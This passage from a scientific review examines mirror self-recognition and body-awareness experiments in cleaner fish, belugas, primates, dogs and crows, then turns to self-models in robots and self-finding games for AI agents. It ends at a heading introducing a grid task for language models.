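The cleaner wrasse is a reef fish that lives by eating parasites off larger fish, so it is good at noticing small dark spots on skin and has a reason to care about them. It can't touch its own throat, but like many fish it scrapes itself against rocks to get rid of irritants.

In *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* (2019), Kohda, Hotta and colleagues gave ten wild-caught wrasse a mirror. Seven attacked their reflection but stopped within a week. From the third to the fifth day, these seven behaved oddly in front of the mirror about 36 times an hour, such as by swimming upside down or dashing along the glass. Each fish favored one or two of these behaviors. Wrasse that faced a real fish through clear glass showed none of them. After the fifth day, the seven spent more time close to the mirror without fighting.

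The experimenters then injected a brown dot, one millimeter by two, just under the skin of eight fish. The dot was made of elastomer, a rubbery dye, and was meant to resemble a parasite. In four of the fish it was on the throat, which a wrasse can't see without a mirror. Three of these four scraped their throats on a rock or the bottom when they had the brown mark and a mirror, 37 times in all. None did so with a transparent mark, or with the brown mark while the mirror was covered. A similar mark on the mirror had no effect.

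Kohda and colleagues offered three readings of their result. The first is that the fish failed the test because their scraping wasn't self-directed. The second is that the fish passed and are therefore self-aware, as Gallup's interpretation of the test implies. The third, which the researchers chose, is that the fish passed but passing doesn't show self-awareness. On this reading, a wrasse treats the reflection as part of its own body without understanding minds, including its own. The researchers also objected to accepting scraping as self-directed in dolphins but not in fish, because a test interpreted differently for different species can't be used to compare them.

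De Waal replied in the same journal that scraping is a fixed habit of many fish, so it is less convincing than behavior an animal shows only in front of a mirror. An injected mark may also hurt or itch. The transparent mark showed that the feeling alone didn't make the fish scrape, but not that they would have scraped at a visible mark they couldn't feel. Rhesus monkeys ignore a mark they can only see, but those with head implants use a mirror to groom around the implant. De Waal calls this a "felt mark test", and he put the wrasse in the same category as the monkeys.

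Gallup and the psychologist James Anderson took an even narrower view, accepting only the evidence for chimpanzees and, to a lesser extent, orangutans as convincing. They asked for repeated studies, ideally in different laboratories, with a reasonable number of animals passing. They also wanted simple checks. Moving the mirror should not restart the aggression, as it did in two macaques. An animal that sees a mark on another animal should not try to remove one from itself. An animal that has never seen a mirror should not pass straight away.

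In *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (2022), Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues ran most of these checks on 35 new fish.

| Mark on the fish, and what it faced | Fish that scraped their throats |
|---|---|
| Transparent mark, mirror | 0 of 8 |
| Brown mark, covered mirror | 0 of 14 |
| Brown mark, mirror | 14 of 14 |
| Blue or green mark, mirror | 0 of 6 |
| Brown mark, another marked fish behind glass | 0 of 6 |
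| Brown mark, mirror for the first time | 5 of 9 |

These results largely rule out the anesthetic as an explanation for the scraping. The fish with blue and green marks had been through the same procedure and saw the same mirror, yet didn't scrape their throats. The first group of eight scraped other parts of their bodies about 3.5 times an hour in every condition, so the mirror wasn't simply exciting them. This is close to the pattern Heyes wanted to see.

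The possibility that the fish felt the mark is harder to rule out. When the experimenters injected the dye three millimeters deep instead of less than one, the fish scraped their throats equally often with and without a mirror, so a wrasse that feels real irritation will scrape without seeing a mark. But de Waal's worry was that a fainter sensation might cause scraping only in combination with the sight of a mark. The best evidence against this comes from the fish that faced another marked fish. Each had a brown implant in its own throat and could see a brown spot, but not an image that moved as it did, and none scraped. The same result rules out a simple rule like "scrape on seeing a parasite." This leaves movement matching, which would produce every result in the table.

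Moving the mirror did not make six other fish aggressive again. Kohda and colleagues concede that the fish might just have grown used to a particular individual.

### Photographs

To test matching directly, Kohda, Bshary and colleagues replaced the mirror with photographs in *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* (2023). Ten wrasse that had never seen a mirror attacked a photograph of themselves about as often as one of a stranger, roughly 25 times in five minutes. After living with a mirror and passing the mark test, they attacked their own photograph 1.4 times on average and a stranger's 20.2 times. In composite photographs, they rarely attacked their own face on a stranger's body (2.1 attacks) but often attacked a stranger's face on their own body (19.0).

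So the fish had learned a face and could recognize it in a still picture. But a fish that models only its environment could do this too, since it may stop attacking any face it has seen for long enough without coming to harm. Kohda and colleagues tried to rule this out by showing the fish photographs of themselves and of a neighbor they had become used to. The fish attacked the neighbor's face 9.1 times and their own 1.5 times. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the fish had known the neighbor for four days but had lived with a mirror for months. A neighbor that had been in view for as long as the mirror would be a better control.

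In the most important experiment, eight wrasse spent a week with a mirror. The experimenters then showed each fish a photograph of itself with a brown mark added to the throat. Six of the eight scraped their own throats. None did so when shown an unmarked photograph of itself or a marked photograph of a fish it had lived beside for a week. Because these fish had never been injected with a mark, they had none to feel, and the still photograph gave them no movement to match.

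This is the best evidence that wrasse connect an image with their own bodies, but it rests on only 22 scrapes, 14 of them by one fish. Three of the six fish that passed scraped only once in an hour. The experimenters always showed each fish the marked photograph of itself before the unmarked one, so novelty may have played some part. Repeating the test with more fish, with the photographs in random order, and with a blue mark as well as a brown one would address most of these problems.

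The photographs don't rule out that the fish matched movements earlier. Kohda and colleagues suggest that a fish first works out that the image is its own by comparing movements, and then remembers the face. The fish would then have a record of how its own body looks, which adds to its self-model, though only information about its appearance.

### Marking the fish before they see a mirror

In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) marked nine wrasse that had never seen a mirror and uncovered one the next morning. Seven attacked the mirror, for between half a minute and half an hour. After a calmer interval, all nine began to approach the mirror, line themselves up with it and look at the image, which Sogawa and colleagues count as contingency testing. Six then scraped their throats within two hours of first seeing the mirror, the fastest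 after about 30 minutes. The first scrape typically came ten minutes after the testing ended.

Sogawa and colleagues argue that associative learning, in which an animal gradually connects events that occur together, could not work so fast. They conclude that the fish must have had a sense of self before seeing the mirror, and they call this the first direct evidence of this in a nonhuman animal.

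But half an hour gives a wrasse many chances to learn how its movements match its reflection, which it sees almost constantly in a tank 45 centimeters long. The photograph paper, by many of the same researchers, lists one-trial long-term memory among the known abilities of cleaner fish. All nine fish also tested the mirror before any of them scraped, for a median of about 14 minutes, and they were probably learning during that time.

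Much of the delay may be the time a fish takes to notice the mark and respond to it, rather than learning time. In the 2022 study, fish that had already lived with a mirror for a week still took an average of 40 minutes to start scraping, compared with 82 minutes for fish that had never seen one. These averages are rough, particularly for the inexperienced fish, of which only five scraped.

The speed counts against learning through reward. Nobody rewarded the fish for scraping, and the first scrape can't have resulted from earlier successes in front of a mirror. But these fish differ from the trained pigeons because they had no training, not because they passed within 30 minutes. Movement matching also predicts a quick pass, because the animal already has a map of its felt body and only has to connect the image to it. If "a sense of self before exposure" means such a map, the fish surely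 had one, but so does any animal that can scrape the right part of its body when it itches.

The 2022 study had already included nearly the same experiment, with nearly the same result. Five of nine inexperienced fish scraped within two hours. Kohda and colleagues wrote then that the result could count for or against self-recognition. Gallup and Anderson had made immediate success a reason for doubt, because an animal should need time to discover what a mirror is. Since one side predicts quick success and the other treats it as disqualifying, such results can't settle much until they agree on how fast is too fast. Gallup's comparison group doesn't help, because he watched only two chimpanzees for 30 minutes.

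Two controls would make the experiment more informative. Inexperienced fish could receive brown, blue or transparent marks at random before they first see a mirror, to check whether the excitement of a first fight causes scraping by itself. Other fish could watch a video of themselves delayed by a minute. They would see the same face and the same mark, but the movements on screen would no longer match their own. If they still scraped, matching movements could not be the explanation.

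The 2025 paper also undermines some of the earlier evidence. In 2019, researchers counted upside-down swimming and dashing as contingency testing, and so as a sign that the fish were progressing toward self-recognition. Sogawa and colleagues saw such movements mostly from the second day on, after the fish had begun to scrape. They now call these movements "mirror-exploring" and use "contingency testing" for the quieter approaches in the first hours. They may well be right, but if researchers can assign the same movements to different phases, the three-phase sequence is weak support for self-recognition in any species.

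On the third and fourth days, three of the fish picked up pieces of shrimp, carried them up 10 to 25 centimeters and dropped them beside the mirror. They followed the shrimp down, watching it in the reflection and touching the glass with their mouths. Sogawa and colleagues think the fish were investigating the mirror with an object other than themselves. If so, the fish would learn how a mirror shows falling objects, which belongs in an environment model. The mirror also may not have been the reason they dropped the shrimp. The experimenters filmed the fish with the mirror for eight hours a day over five days, but they filmed the five comparison fish, which had shrimp and no mirror, for only two hours. The article doesn't report whether any of those five dropped shrimp, and two hours of filming could easily have missed such rare behavior.

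### Whether self-recognition comes in degrees

Gallup saw a sharp break between the great apes and all other animals. De Waal thinks self-awareness is unlikely to have appeared all at once in a few species, and proposes that it develops in layers. Some birds repeatedly attack their reflection in a window, while cats and dogs soon learn to ignore theirs. Monkeys and grey parrots use mirrors to find hidden objects, and apes play with their own image.

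*The monkey in the mirror* (de Waal, Dindo and colleagues, 2005) compared how 14 capuchin monkeys reacted to a mirror, a monkey they knew and a stranger. Females made eye contact with the mirror image about 38 times as often as with a stranger, and males about 11 times as often. The difference was present the first time they saw a mirror. Capuchins don't pass the mark test, but they evidently don't mistake their reflection for a stranger.

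De Waal also argues that every animal needs some concept of itself. A monkey, for example, has to know whether a branch will bear its weight before it jumps. He therefore wants many kinds of test, including ones without mirrors, such as whether a macaque can pick out the cursor it controls on a screen. Using varied tests fits a functional account of self-models, since an animal could have any combination of a map of its body, a link from an image to that map and a memory of its own face. However, de Waal's comparison of self-awareness to the layers of an onion suggests a fixed order, and it is not obvious what that order is. He ranked the wrasse with the monkeys because it might have felt its mark. The later photograph test had no mark the fish could feel, so by that standard the wrasse should rank above animals that seem to understand more about mirrors in other ways.

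Sogawa and colleagues believe that self-awareness goes back at least to the first bony fishes, some 450 million years ago, and reject both Gallup's sharp break and de Waal's gradual increase. They also believe that animals that use mirrors as tools have probably already recognized themselves. This inference is weak because a monkey looking for food with a mirror needs to know where the reflected things really are, and it can learn that without working out which of them is itself.

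### A whale that turned its head

The mark test is harder to score in animals that cannot touch or scrape the mark. Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales*, analyzed 2001 recordings of four belugas at the New York Aquarium. Two of the whales, Natasha and her daughter Maris, took an interest in the mirror. They blew bubbles and bit them, rolled over and stretched their necks in front of it. They did almost none of this in front of a transparent panel. Their trainers then drew marks on them with black lipstick. A whale passed if it turned the marked part of its body toward the mirror.

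Natasha passed one of the 13 tests that the researchers could analyze, and Maris passed none of hers. In the test she passed, Natasha had a mark behind her right ear. She spent 220 seconds at the mirror after being marked, compared with 23 seconds before, and kept the marked area facing the mirror for 85 percent of that time.

This is weak evidence. Natasha also had 17 mirror tests with an invisible mark and passed none, but if the marks made no difference and she was bound to have one unusual session in the 30, there was a 43 percent chance that it would fall among the 13 with a visible mark. In the early mirror sessions, before any marks, she had also turned her right eye to the mirror nine times and her left eye once, so a mark on the right was on the side she already tended to show. Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues (2022), in *Through the looking glass*, used a better design with dolphins.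 They marked the areas around both eyes at the same time, one with visible dye and the other with transparent dye, so that each animal served as its own control, much as Heyes had proposed for chimpanzees.

### Why failure is ambiguous

To pass the mark test, an animal has to notice the mark in the mirror, want to do something about it, and be able to reach it or at least make a recognizable attempt. Kohda and colleagues point out that an animal can fail at any of these steps. It may have poor eyesight or rely mostly on smell. It may avoid looking at the reflection because it treats a stare as a threat, or it may not mind having paint on its face. An experimenter can tell an AI agent what to look for in a mirror, but an animal will respond to the mark only if it has its own motivation to do so.

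The clearest example of how the choice of mark affects the result comes from six wrasse that ignored blue and green marks but scraped at brown ones. If the experimenters had used only blue, they would have recorded six failures and might have concluded that wrasse don't recognize themselves. Even in species that pass, some individuals fail. According to figures Kohda and colleagues collected in 2022, only about 40 percent of 97 chimpanzees passed, and only around 65 percent of human infants pass by 18 months.

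Experimenters can check whether an animal is motivated to remove a mark by putting the same mark where the animal can see it directly. In a 2019 study, wrasse marked on their sides scraped there without a mirror, so they could see the marks and wanted them gone. If an animal removes marks it sees directly but ignores those it sees only in a mirror, it probably hasn't connected the image with its body, rather than lacking motivation. It may still have a good model of its body, which it uses to squeeze through gaps.

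Even with this control, a failed test doesn't show that a whole species is unable to pass. In *Self-recognition in chimpanzees and orangutans, but not gorillas* (1981), Suarez and Gallup confirmed separately that their gorillas were interested in such marks and motivated to touch them, but the gorillas still failed the mirror test. Other gorillas have since passed, about 30 percent of the 15 in the 2022 figures.

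## Control and body tasks in animals

The cursor tasks that de Waal suggested give the experimenter more control than a mirror does. A reflection always moves exactly as the animal moves, but a computer can make a cursor follow the animal's hand fully, partly, late or not at all. In tasks with mats and openings, the experimenter can similarly control whether the animal's weight or size gets in its way.

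### The comparator account

The usual explanation of how animals tell their own effects from other events is the *comparator account*. The animal uses a copy of its motor command to predict what it will sense, as in the explanation of the fly in the striped cylinder. If the prediction matches what it senses, the animal treats the event as its own doing. If not, something else probably contributed to the event. On this account, people should feel less responsible for an effect that comes late or goes in the wrong direction, and they do.

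Experimenters can ask people "Did you do that?", although *Sense of Agency*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, points out that the question may seem bizarre when nobody else could have done it. They can't ask an animal, so they show it two cursors, only one of which it controls, and reward it for choosing that one.

### Chimpanzees with a trackball

*The perception of self-agency in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (Kaneko and Tomonaga, 2011) tested three adult females. Each chimpanzee used a trackball to steer one of two identical cursors toward a target. The computer moved the other cursor by replaying movements the same chimpanzee had made in an earlier game. When she hit the target or ran out of time, she had to touch the cursor she had been steering, and got a piece of apple or a raisin if she was right. *I control therefore I am* (Banguet and Hood, 2011) reports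 that all three chose correctly more than 90 percent of the time. The interview with Kaneko in Live Science's *Amazing! Chimps Play Video Games and Grasp Who's Who* gives 99 percent.

Because the distractor was a replay, it had the same speed and wobbles as the chimpanzee's own cursor, so she could not choose by style of movement. But she might have used other visual cues. For example, her own cursor would tend to head for the current target, while a replay might head for where an earlier target had been.

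The second experiment tested this by disconnecting the trackball on some trials. One cursor then repeated movements the chimpanzee had made earlier, and the other repeated the movements of a decoy. She should have kept choosing the cursor she had once steered if she was relying on how the cursors looked, but done badly if she was relying on the link with her hand. Kaneko and Tomonaga concluded that the chimpanzees were monitoring their own actions, and that simple responses to visual cues could not explain their success.

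A third experiment tested only the best performer, with a cursor that responded late or moved at an angle to the trackball. Her performance fell sharply, as the comparator account predicts. Live Science describes it as even worse than random guessing, which is odd because a chimpanzee that couldn't tell the cursors apart would still be right half the time. A score well below half would mean that she preferred the replay. Perhaps she did, because it still moved the way her cursor normally did, but it is hard to know from one animal.

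Kaneko and Tomonaga studied the effect of goals separately. In *Relative Contributions of Kinematical Information and Goal Representation* (2010), a chimpanzee could hit either of two targets on a screen. She took longer to find her cursor when the distractor was heading for the target she was aiming at than when it was heading for the other. People showed no such effect. Their 2012 paper, *Relative contributions of goal representation and kinematic information to self-monitoring by chimpanzees*, reported that chimpanzees had trouble with a distractor that moved toward the target even when its movements did not match theirs. Kaneko and Tomonaga think chimpanzees identify their actions mainly by the goal, while people combine the goal with the details of the movement.

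### Rhesus monkeys with a joystick

Rhesus monkeys usually fail the mark test, but they can identify the cursor they control. In *Self-agency in rhesus monkeys*, Couchman (2012) trained monkeys and people to move a cursor with a joystick while a distractor partly matched their movements. The four male monkeys and 40 students both picked out their own cursor more often than chance, according to University at Buffalo's *Rhesus Monkeys Have a Form of Self Awareness* (2011).

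In a second study, from 2015, Couchman tested six monkeys with three kinds of distractor cursor. One partly matched the joystick, one moved at random, and one always moved in the opposite direction. After a few seconds of play, the monkey picked the cursor it had controlled from a list that included the distractor. The monkeys did best when the distractor moved in the opposite direction.

In Pacific Standard's *The Monkeys Know What’s Up*, Couchman concludes from this result that the monkeys used awareness of their own intentions as well as visual tracking. The opposite cursor starts and stops with the monkey's own and covers the same distance, so the two look alike except that only one goes where the monkey sends it.

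The result shows that the monkeys didn't only check whether a cursor moved when their hand moved, since that strategy would have left them at chance against the opposite cursor. But the result doesn't require awareness of intentions, because a monkey could also compare the cursor's direction with its hand's.

In *Launch! Self-Agency as a Discriminative Cue for Humans (Homo sapiens) and Monkeys* (2021), Smith, Church and colleagues tested both species without using cursors. The subjects watched an object launch across the screen and had to sort each launch into one of two categories, depending on whether their own response had controlled it. Nobody told them this rule. The monkeys got no instructions and the people got very few, and both learned by trial and error.

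Afterwards, the people described the categories. Those who didn't mention their own control rarely did better than chance. Among those who mentioned it, accuracy depended heavily on the time between the button press and the launch. The monkeys' accuracy varied with this interval in the same way, so Smith and colleagues suggest that some animals may also use their own agency to sort events.

The similarity is suggestive, but a monkey could produce the same pattern by learning that launches soon after a press belong in one category. *A comparative study of causal perception in Guinea baboons (Papio papio)* (Meewis, Barezzi and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. The baboons learned to tell apart displays in which one object appears to set another moving, with or without a gap in space or time. Unlike human adults, they did not learn more easily when the categories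 separated causal from non-causal events. So monkeys can evidently sort events by timing and spacing without grouping them by cause, although these baboons judged collisions between objects, not the effects of their own presses.

### Is correlation enough?

A few lines of code could pass most of the cursor tests. At each moment, the program computes the cosine of the angle between the hand's direction and each cursor's direction, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at a right angle and −1 if they are opposed. It averages each cursor's values over the trial and picks the cursor with the higher average.

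The subject's own cursor scores 1. A cursor that moves at random scores about 0, and one that copies the hand half the time and otherwise moves at random scores about 0.5. The opposite cursor scores −1, so it is the easiest to reject, and Couchman's monkeys did best against it. The correlation program therefore also predicts the result he offers as evidence of self-agency.

The program handles the chimpanzee experiments nearly as well. A replay unrelated to the current hand movements scores about 0. If the trackball is disconnected, neither cursor has a reliable advantage. If the cursor moves at 45 degrees to the hand, its score drops to 0.71, and at 90 degrees it drops to 0. A delay lowers the score whenever the hand changes direction.

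The goal experiments are harder to explain with the program. Two cursors heading for the same target often move in similar directions, which might slow the program too, but Kaneko and Tomonaga still found the difficulty in chimpanzees when the movements didn't match. Adding a rule that the animal's own cursor is the one that goes to a target, as the game requires, doesn't explain the experiment with two targets, because the distractor was heading for a target either way. The difficulty depended on whether the chimpanzee had chosen that target. Her choice is a state of her own, which someone watching the screen would have to guess from her movements, so this result is better evidence that she uses information about herself than the 99 percent accuracy is.

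In people, too, more than a learned link between action and result seems to be involved. In *The Sense of Agency as Tracking Control*, Caspar, Desantis and colleagues (2016) taught participants that moving each of two fingers produced a different tone. Later, each movement also made a robot hand move either the same finger or a different one. People tend to perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time when they feel they caused the effect, so the experimenters asked how long the delay between movement and tone seemed. The expected tone shortened the perceived delay more than the unexpected tone did, but only if the robot had moved the same finger as the participant. If the learned link were enough, the robot's finger shouldn't have mattered. A similar test could be tried in animals without asking them about delays. A monkey's joystick could move a visible lever, which in turn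 moves the cursor, and on some trials the lever could go the wrong way while the cursor still went the right way.

An animal can score perfectly in a cursor task without working out which hand is its own, because it feels only its own hand, much as a game-playing program receives only its own key presses through a dedicated input. It only has to match a cursor to that hand. These tasks also don't show that the animal uses a copy of the motor command, since it could compare the cursor with the movement it feels. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter could let a monkey's hand rest on the joystick while a motor moves both, so that the monkey feels the movement without having commanded it. If the monkey still identified the cursor as its own just as confidently, the felt movement would be enough for it to do so.

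### Yoked controls, replays and new displays

In a yoked control, one animal's actions produce events, and a second animal receives the same events at the same times whatever it does. If a monkey that controls launches behaves differently from its yoked partner, the number and timing of the launches can't be the reason, because both saw the same ones. The partner may still by chance press its button just before a launch, so the experimenter has to check how often this happens.

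A difference between the two animals shows that control matters, but it might matter only by changing how they learn. *Agency rescues competition for credit assignment among predictive cues* (2021) compares animals in an "Agency" condition with animals in a "Passive" one and reports that control affects what they learn about cues that predict reward. The simulations in the paper reproduce the basic effects with a standard learning model and one extra assumption, that outcomes better than expected count for more when the animal is in control. The model contains no representation of the animal. (One of its predictions, that animals with control would end up responding more, was not borne out.)

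A yoked monkey sees events that another monkey produced. Monkeys may differ in speed or in how often they overshoot, so an animal could pick its own cursor by recognizing its usual way of moving, whether or not it is in control. Replaying the subject's own movements rules out this explanation because the replay has the same style.

Replays could also test for this kind of recognition. Suppose the experimenter disconnects the trackball, has one cursor replay the chimpanzee's own past movements and the other replay another chimpanzee's, and rewards her for choosing her own. She controls neither cursor, so she can't find hers by checking which one follows her current hand movements. Success would suggest that she has a record of how she tends to move, provided she had seen the other chimpanzee's movements equally often beforehand.

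Testing an animal on new displays shows how general its solution is. Khvatov asks for transfer to new actions or to a different part of the body. An animal that has learned "choose the white dot that goes the way my hand goes" will fail if its hand now controls the pitch of a sound or the size of a circle. If it picks the event it controls on the first few trials, it must have learned something broader about contingency. It can also vary its movements to see what changes with them. Khvatov counts this checking as stronger evidence than good performance alone, especially if it increases when the usual link between action and effect breaks.

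### Standing on the thing one has to hand over

In the body-as-obstacle task, an animal stands on a mat and has to hand over an object attached to the mat. It must step off first, because its own weight holds the mat down.

*Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success* (2017) describes a version with a stick tied to the mat by a rope. Because an elephant might simply learn that stepping off the mat is part of passing the stick, the experimenters ran a control in which they disconnected the rope from the mat but left everything else in place. The elephant still had to bring its front feet forward off the mat to reach the experimenter, but its back feet could stay on it. An elephant that understands when its body is in the way should leave the mat more often when the stick is attached.

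Lenkei, Faragó and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs (Canis familiaris) recognize their own body as a physical obstacle*, gave the task to 32 dogs, which had to hand an object to their owners. In the main control, the object was attached to the ground, so it was just as stuck but leaving the mat wouldn't free it. The dogs left the mat more often and sooner when the object was attached to the mat. According to the summary of this study in *Hooded Crows (Corvus cornix) May Be Aware of Their Own Body Size*, dogs that left when the object was fixed to the ground had more often let go of it first, as a dog that is giving up would, while those that left when it was fixed to the mat more often still had it in their mouths.

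A dog pulling at the mat also feels it tighten under its paws, which may be unpleasant enough to make it step off. To check this, the experimenters themselves pulled on a rope tied to the mat. The dogs stayed on significantly more often than in the real test, so the feeling under their paws does not by itself explain why they stepped off in that test.

The dogs may still have responded to the combination of pulling and feeling the mat tighten. In that case, they detected a link between pulling with their mouths and what they felt under their feet, which is less than knowing that they are heavy. Khvatov therefore gives more credit to an animal that steps off before it has pulled and failed. Another possible control is to have the dog stand beside the mat while a sandbag on the mat keeps the object stuck. A dog that understands the problem should push the bag instead of moving itself, though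 it may first need some practice moving sandbags.

### Choosing an opening that fits

In *That dog won't fit* (2019), dogs faced a wall with one opening in it. They were slower to approach an opening that was too small than a large one. When the experimenters made the opening smaller from trial to trial, the dogs slowed down before they reached the one they could not use. When the experimenters enlarged the opening again, significantly more dogs tried to go through, which suggests that the dogs had not just become tired or bored.

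*Can Dogs Limbo?* (2021) reports a similar delay for openings that were almost too low. It also reports that the final height of the opening was related to each dog's height at the shoulders, elbows and eyes. This relation is weaker evidence that dogs know their own height, because the experimenters lowered the opening until the dog no longer fitted, and a tall dog stops fitting sooner than a short one whether or not it knows how tall it is. The delay is more informative because it comes before the dog touches anything.

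But animals may also approach a small hole slowly because squeezing through it is unpleasant. According to *Wistar Male Rats (Rattus norvegicus domestica) Are Aware of Their Dimensions* (2024), cats and dogs approach low holes more slowly than narrow ones, while rats and ferrets show no such difference. Crouching may well be more trouble for a dog than for a ferret.

Giving animals a choice between routes avoids some of these problems. In *Body Awareness Does Not Need a Pedigree*, Dobos and Pongrácz (2025) put a reward behind a transparent fence that mixed-breed dogs could either walk around or cross through an opening, which was comfortably large for some dogs and just passable for others. They found that the dogs took their own size into account when choosing a route. Dogs that paid close attention to a person demonstrating the detour were more likely to take it even when the opening was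 large, so the choice doesn't depend on size alone.

Animals may also simply prefer large openings. In *Influence of agility training on body-size and object solidity perception* (2026), both trained and untrained dogs preferred large openings to medium and small ones. The trained dogs also preferred horizontal openings to vertical ones, probably because most obstacles on an agility course are horizontal or round. The dogs' training, rather than their size, seems to explain this choice.

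The crows in the hooded crow study faced a better test, since a larger hole could be the wrong shape for them. When the hole that fitted was lower than the one that didn't, they more often went first to the larger hole. *Ferrets (Mustela furo) Are Aware of Their Dimensions* (2023), which compares the two species, notes that the crows usually didn't try to enter it, but still treats their approaches as mistakes. Khvatov would separate approaching from trying to enter, because an animal may approach a hole to inspect it. On that view, a crow that inspects the larger hole and then goes through the smaller one has done rather well.

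### Varying the animal separately from the obstacle

To meet Khvatov's standard for self-representation, an experimenter has to vary some property of the animal, such as its width or weight, separately from the obstacle, either across individuals or across trials. The animal's choice should then depend on how that property compares with the obstacle. Suppose two dogs, one 40 centimeters tall and the other 60, each approach an opening 50 centimeters high. If both hesitate, they are probably responding to the opening. If only the taller dog hesitates, its height affects its behavior in some way.

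That "somehow" could mean several things. For example, the taller dog may have bumped its head on similar openings before. Khvatov lists the simpler explanations that an experimenter must exclude, and most of the controls below are also his.

| Simpler explanation | How it could produce a pass | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for larger openings | The largest opening is often one that fits | Pair a small opening that fits with a larger one that doesn't |
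| Correction after failure | The animal hits the edge and tries elsewhere | Score the first attempt, before contact |
| Reinforcement history | Certain openings have led to food | Use new sizes, shapes and positions |
| Side bias | The animal favors the side with the correct opening | Put the correct opening on each side equally often |
| Cues from the experimenter | The animal follows someone's gaze or posture | Keep people who know the answer out of sight |
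| Familiarity, or habituation and its reversal | The animal reacts to how new an opening is | Randomize the order and match earlier exposure |
| Simple stimulus discrimination | The animal learns which shape to enter | Scale the openings to each animal |
| Sensorimotor or ecological calibration | Practice has tuned its movements to gaps of this kind | Change the animal's size |

These controls matter for broad claims about animals. The rat paper suggests that all animals probably have body-size awareness. Its evidence includes a snake that can learn by trial and error which holes are too small. Learning which holes to avoid is one of the explanations on Khvatov's list, so the snake adds little support.

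Khvatov considers size and weight the clearest cases of self-representation in animals, and urges more caution about agency, where ordinary learning from reward explains much of the behavior. Calibration is still a problem for the size tasks, because an adult dog has spent years going through gaps with the same body and may have learned which gaps are passable without representing its own size.

Changing the dog's size would help show whether it takes its own width into account. Suppose a dog 30 centimeters wide wears a stiff padded jacket that makes it 40 centimeters wide. It spends a day in a room with single posts to brush against but no gaps, then meets an opening 35 centimeters wide, which it would normally walk through. If it has only learned which openings are passable, it should try this one and get stuck. If it compares the opening with its current width, it should refuse on the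 first trial but still go through a 50-centimeter opening. A thin jacket of the same weight would show whether wearing a jacket makes dogs reluctant in general. The experimenter could also add a matched other by putting the padded jacket on a second dog and letting the first watch it brush against the posts. This should not change which openings the first dog is willing to enter.

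## Mirrors and self-location tasks for machines that act

An experimenter can change a robot's body more easily than a dog's. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that had to work out how its parts fitted together. It moved its joints, measured how its body tilted, and searched for body plans that would have produced the same tilts. It then used the best plan to develop a gait in simulation and tried that gait on the floor. When the experimenters removed part of a leg, the robot revised the plan and found a new gait.

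The floor was the same before and after the damage, so only the robot's model of itself had to change. The plan counts as a self-model, but the designers built it in, as Haber and colleagues built in theirs. The experiment shows only that a self-model helps a damaged robot.

### Engineered solutions

Designers have also built robots that recognize themselves in a mirror. In *Robot self/other distinction* (2020), a small neural network takes seven numbers describing the state of the robot's body and predicts where the robot's hand will appear in the camera image. The network learns while the robot moves its hand in front of a mirror for ten seconds. The robot then keeps moving its hand left and right, comparing each prediction with what the camera shows. Matches raise its estimate of the probability that it is looking at itself, and any unexpected movement lowers that estimate. *Proprioceptive-visual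 correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) relies on the same kind of match between the movement a robot senses in its body and the movement it sees.

This program implements Mitchell's kinesthetic-visual matching and shows that matching can work. It provides little evidence about a general agent, because the designers had already solved the hard part, which is noticing that a mirror might contain information about one's own body. They did this by having the program compare the image only with the robot's hand. *MirrorBench* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes earlier robot mirror tests as simplified or dependent on strong prior knowledge.

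*Body Discovery of Embodied AI* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible program. It enters a simulated room containing objects such as drones, robotic dogs and lights, with no information about which of them it controls. It sends control signals in random order, mixed with pauses, and estimates each signal's effect on each object by comparing it with doing nothing, as Wilkins and Stathis do.

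The program then uses a statistical test to decide which objects it controls. Suppose a drone moves one meter whenever the program sends signal 1 and otherwise stays put. The program sends the signal five times and pauses five times, in one of 252 possible orders. Only the actual order and its exact opposite would give a difference in movement between signals and pauses as large as the one observed. The probability of such a result by chance is therefore 2/252, or about 0.8 percent, so the program counts the drone as part of its body.

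With drones alone and the strictest threshold, the program found 97 percent of the objects it controlled, and 99 percent of the objects it picked were ones it controlled. In rooms that mixed dogs, drones and lights, the figures fell to 56 and 59 percent. Adding other agents that moved some of the objects made little difference.

Sun and colleagues then put a mirror in the room and report that the program partly passes the mirror test. However, they asked it to find both the real objects and their reflections, and counted the reflections as correct. By this standard, a chimpanzee would have to take its reflection for a second body of its own to pass. A reflected drone responds to every signal just as the real one does, so the program can't tell them apart by their responses. A pressure plate on the real floor could distinguish them, because only the real drone can set it off.

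### Games in which the player has to find itself

Sun and colleagues wrote their program to answer one question, but a general agent has to notice that question while it is trying to do something else. De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues studied this by building "self-finding" games, modeled on simple video games, in which players must pick themselves out of several candidates. *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* reports that 124 people were nearly optimal at this, while well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms were far from optimal, even though they can learn much more complex video games.

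Even an optimal player needs extra key presses, on average, when it doesn't know which token it controls. Suppose four identical tokens and a goal stand in one row of a large grid, with three tokens to the left of the goal and one to the right. The player controls one token, each is equally likely to be the one, and the others never move. Any key press reveals which token the player controls. If the player presses "right" first, there is a 3/4 chance that it moves closer to the goal. Otherwise it moves one cell farther away, which adds two presses, including the one that undoes the move. Not knowing therefore adds half a press on average. A player that tries "up" first always adds two presses, and a player that assumes it controls the same token as in the last game may add many more.

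In *The computational self*, Paul calls this kind of task "the avatar problem". She proposes that people also solve it in ordinary life, by combining what they see and feel with representations of themselves from the outside.

The gap between people and algorithms has more than one possible cause. Adults come to such a game after years of moving cursors and characters, whereas a reinforcement learning algorithm usually starts with no experience. An algorithm that chooses each action from the current screen alone can't tell which of several identical tokens it controls, however long it trains. A fairer comparison would be to train a network with memory on thousands of games in which the controlled token changes at random, and then give it a new game.

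The hidden-variable objection also applies to the human players, who may have solved a general puzzle about which object is special without using anything specific to themselves. An experimenter could check this with a matched game in which a computer makes the same sequence of key presses while the player watches and then says which token the keys move. The evidence on the screen would be identical in both games. If people found the token faster when they pressed the keys themselves, self-location would involve more than solving the general puzzle.

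### A grid task for language models

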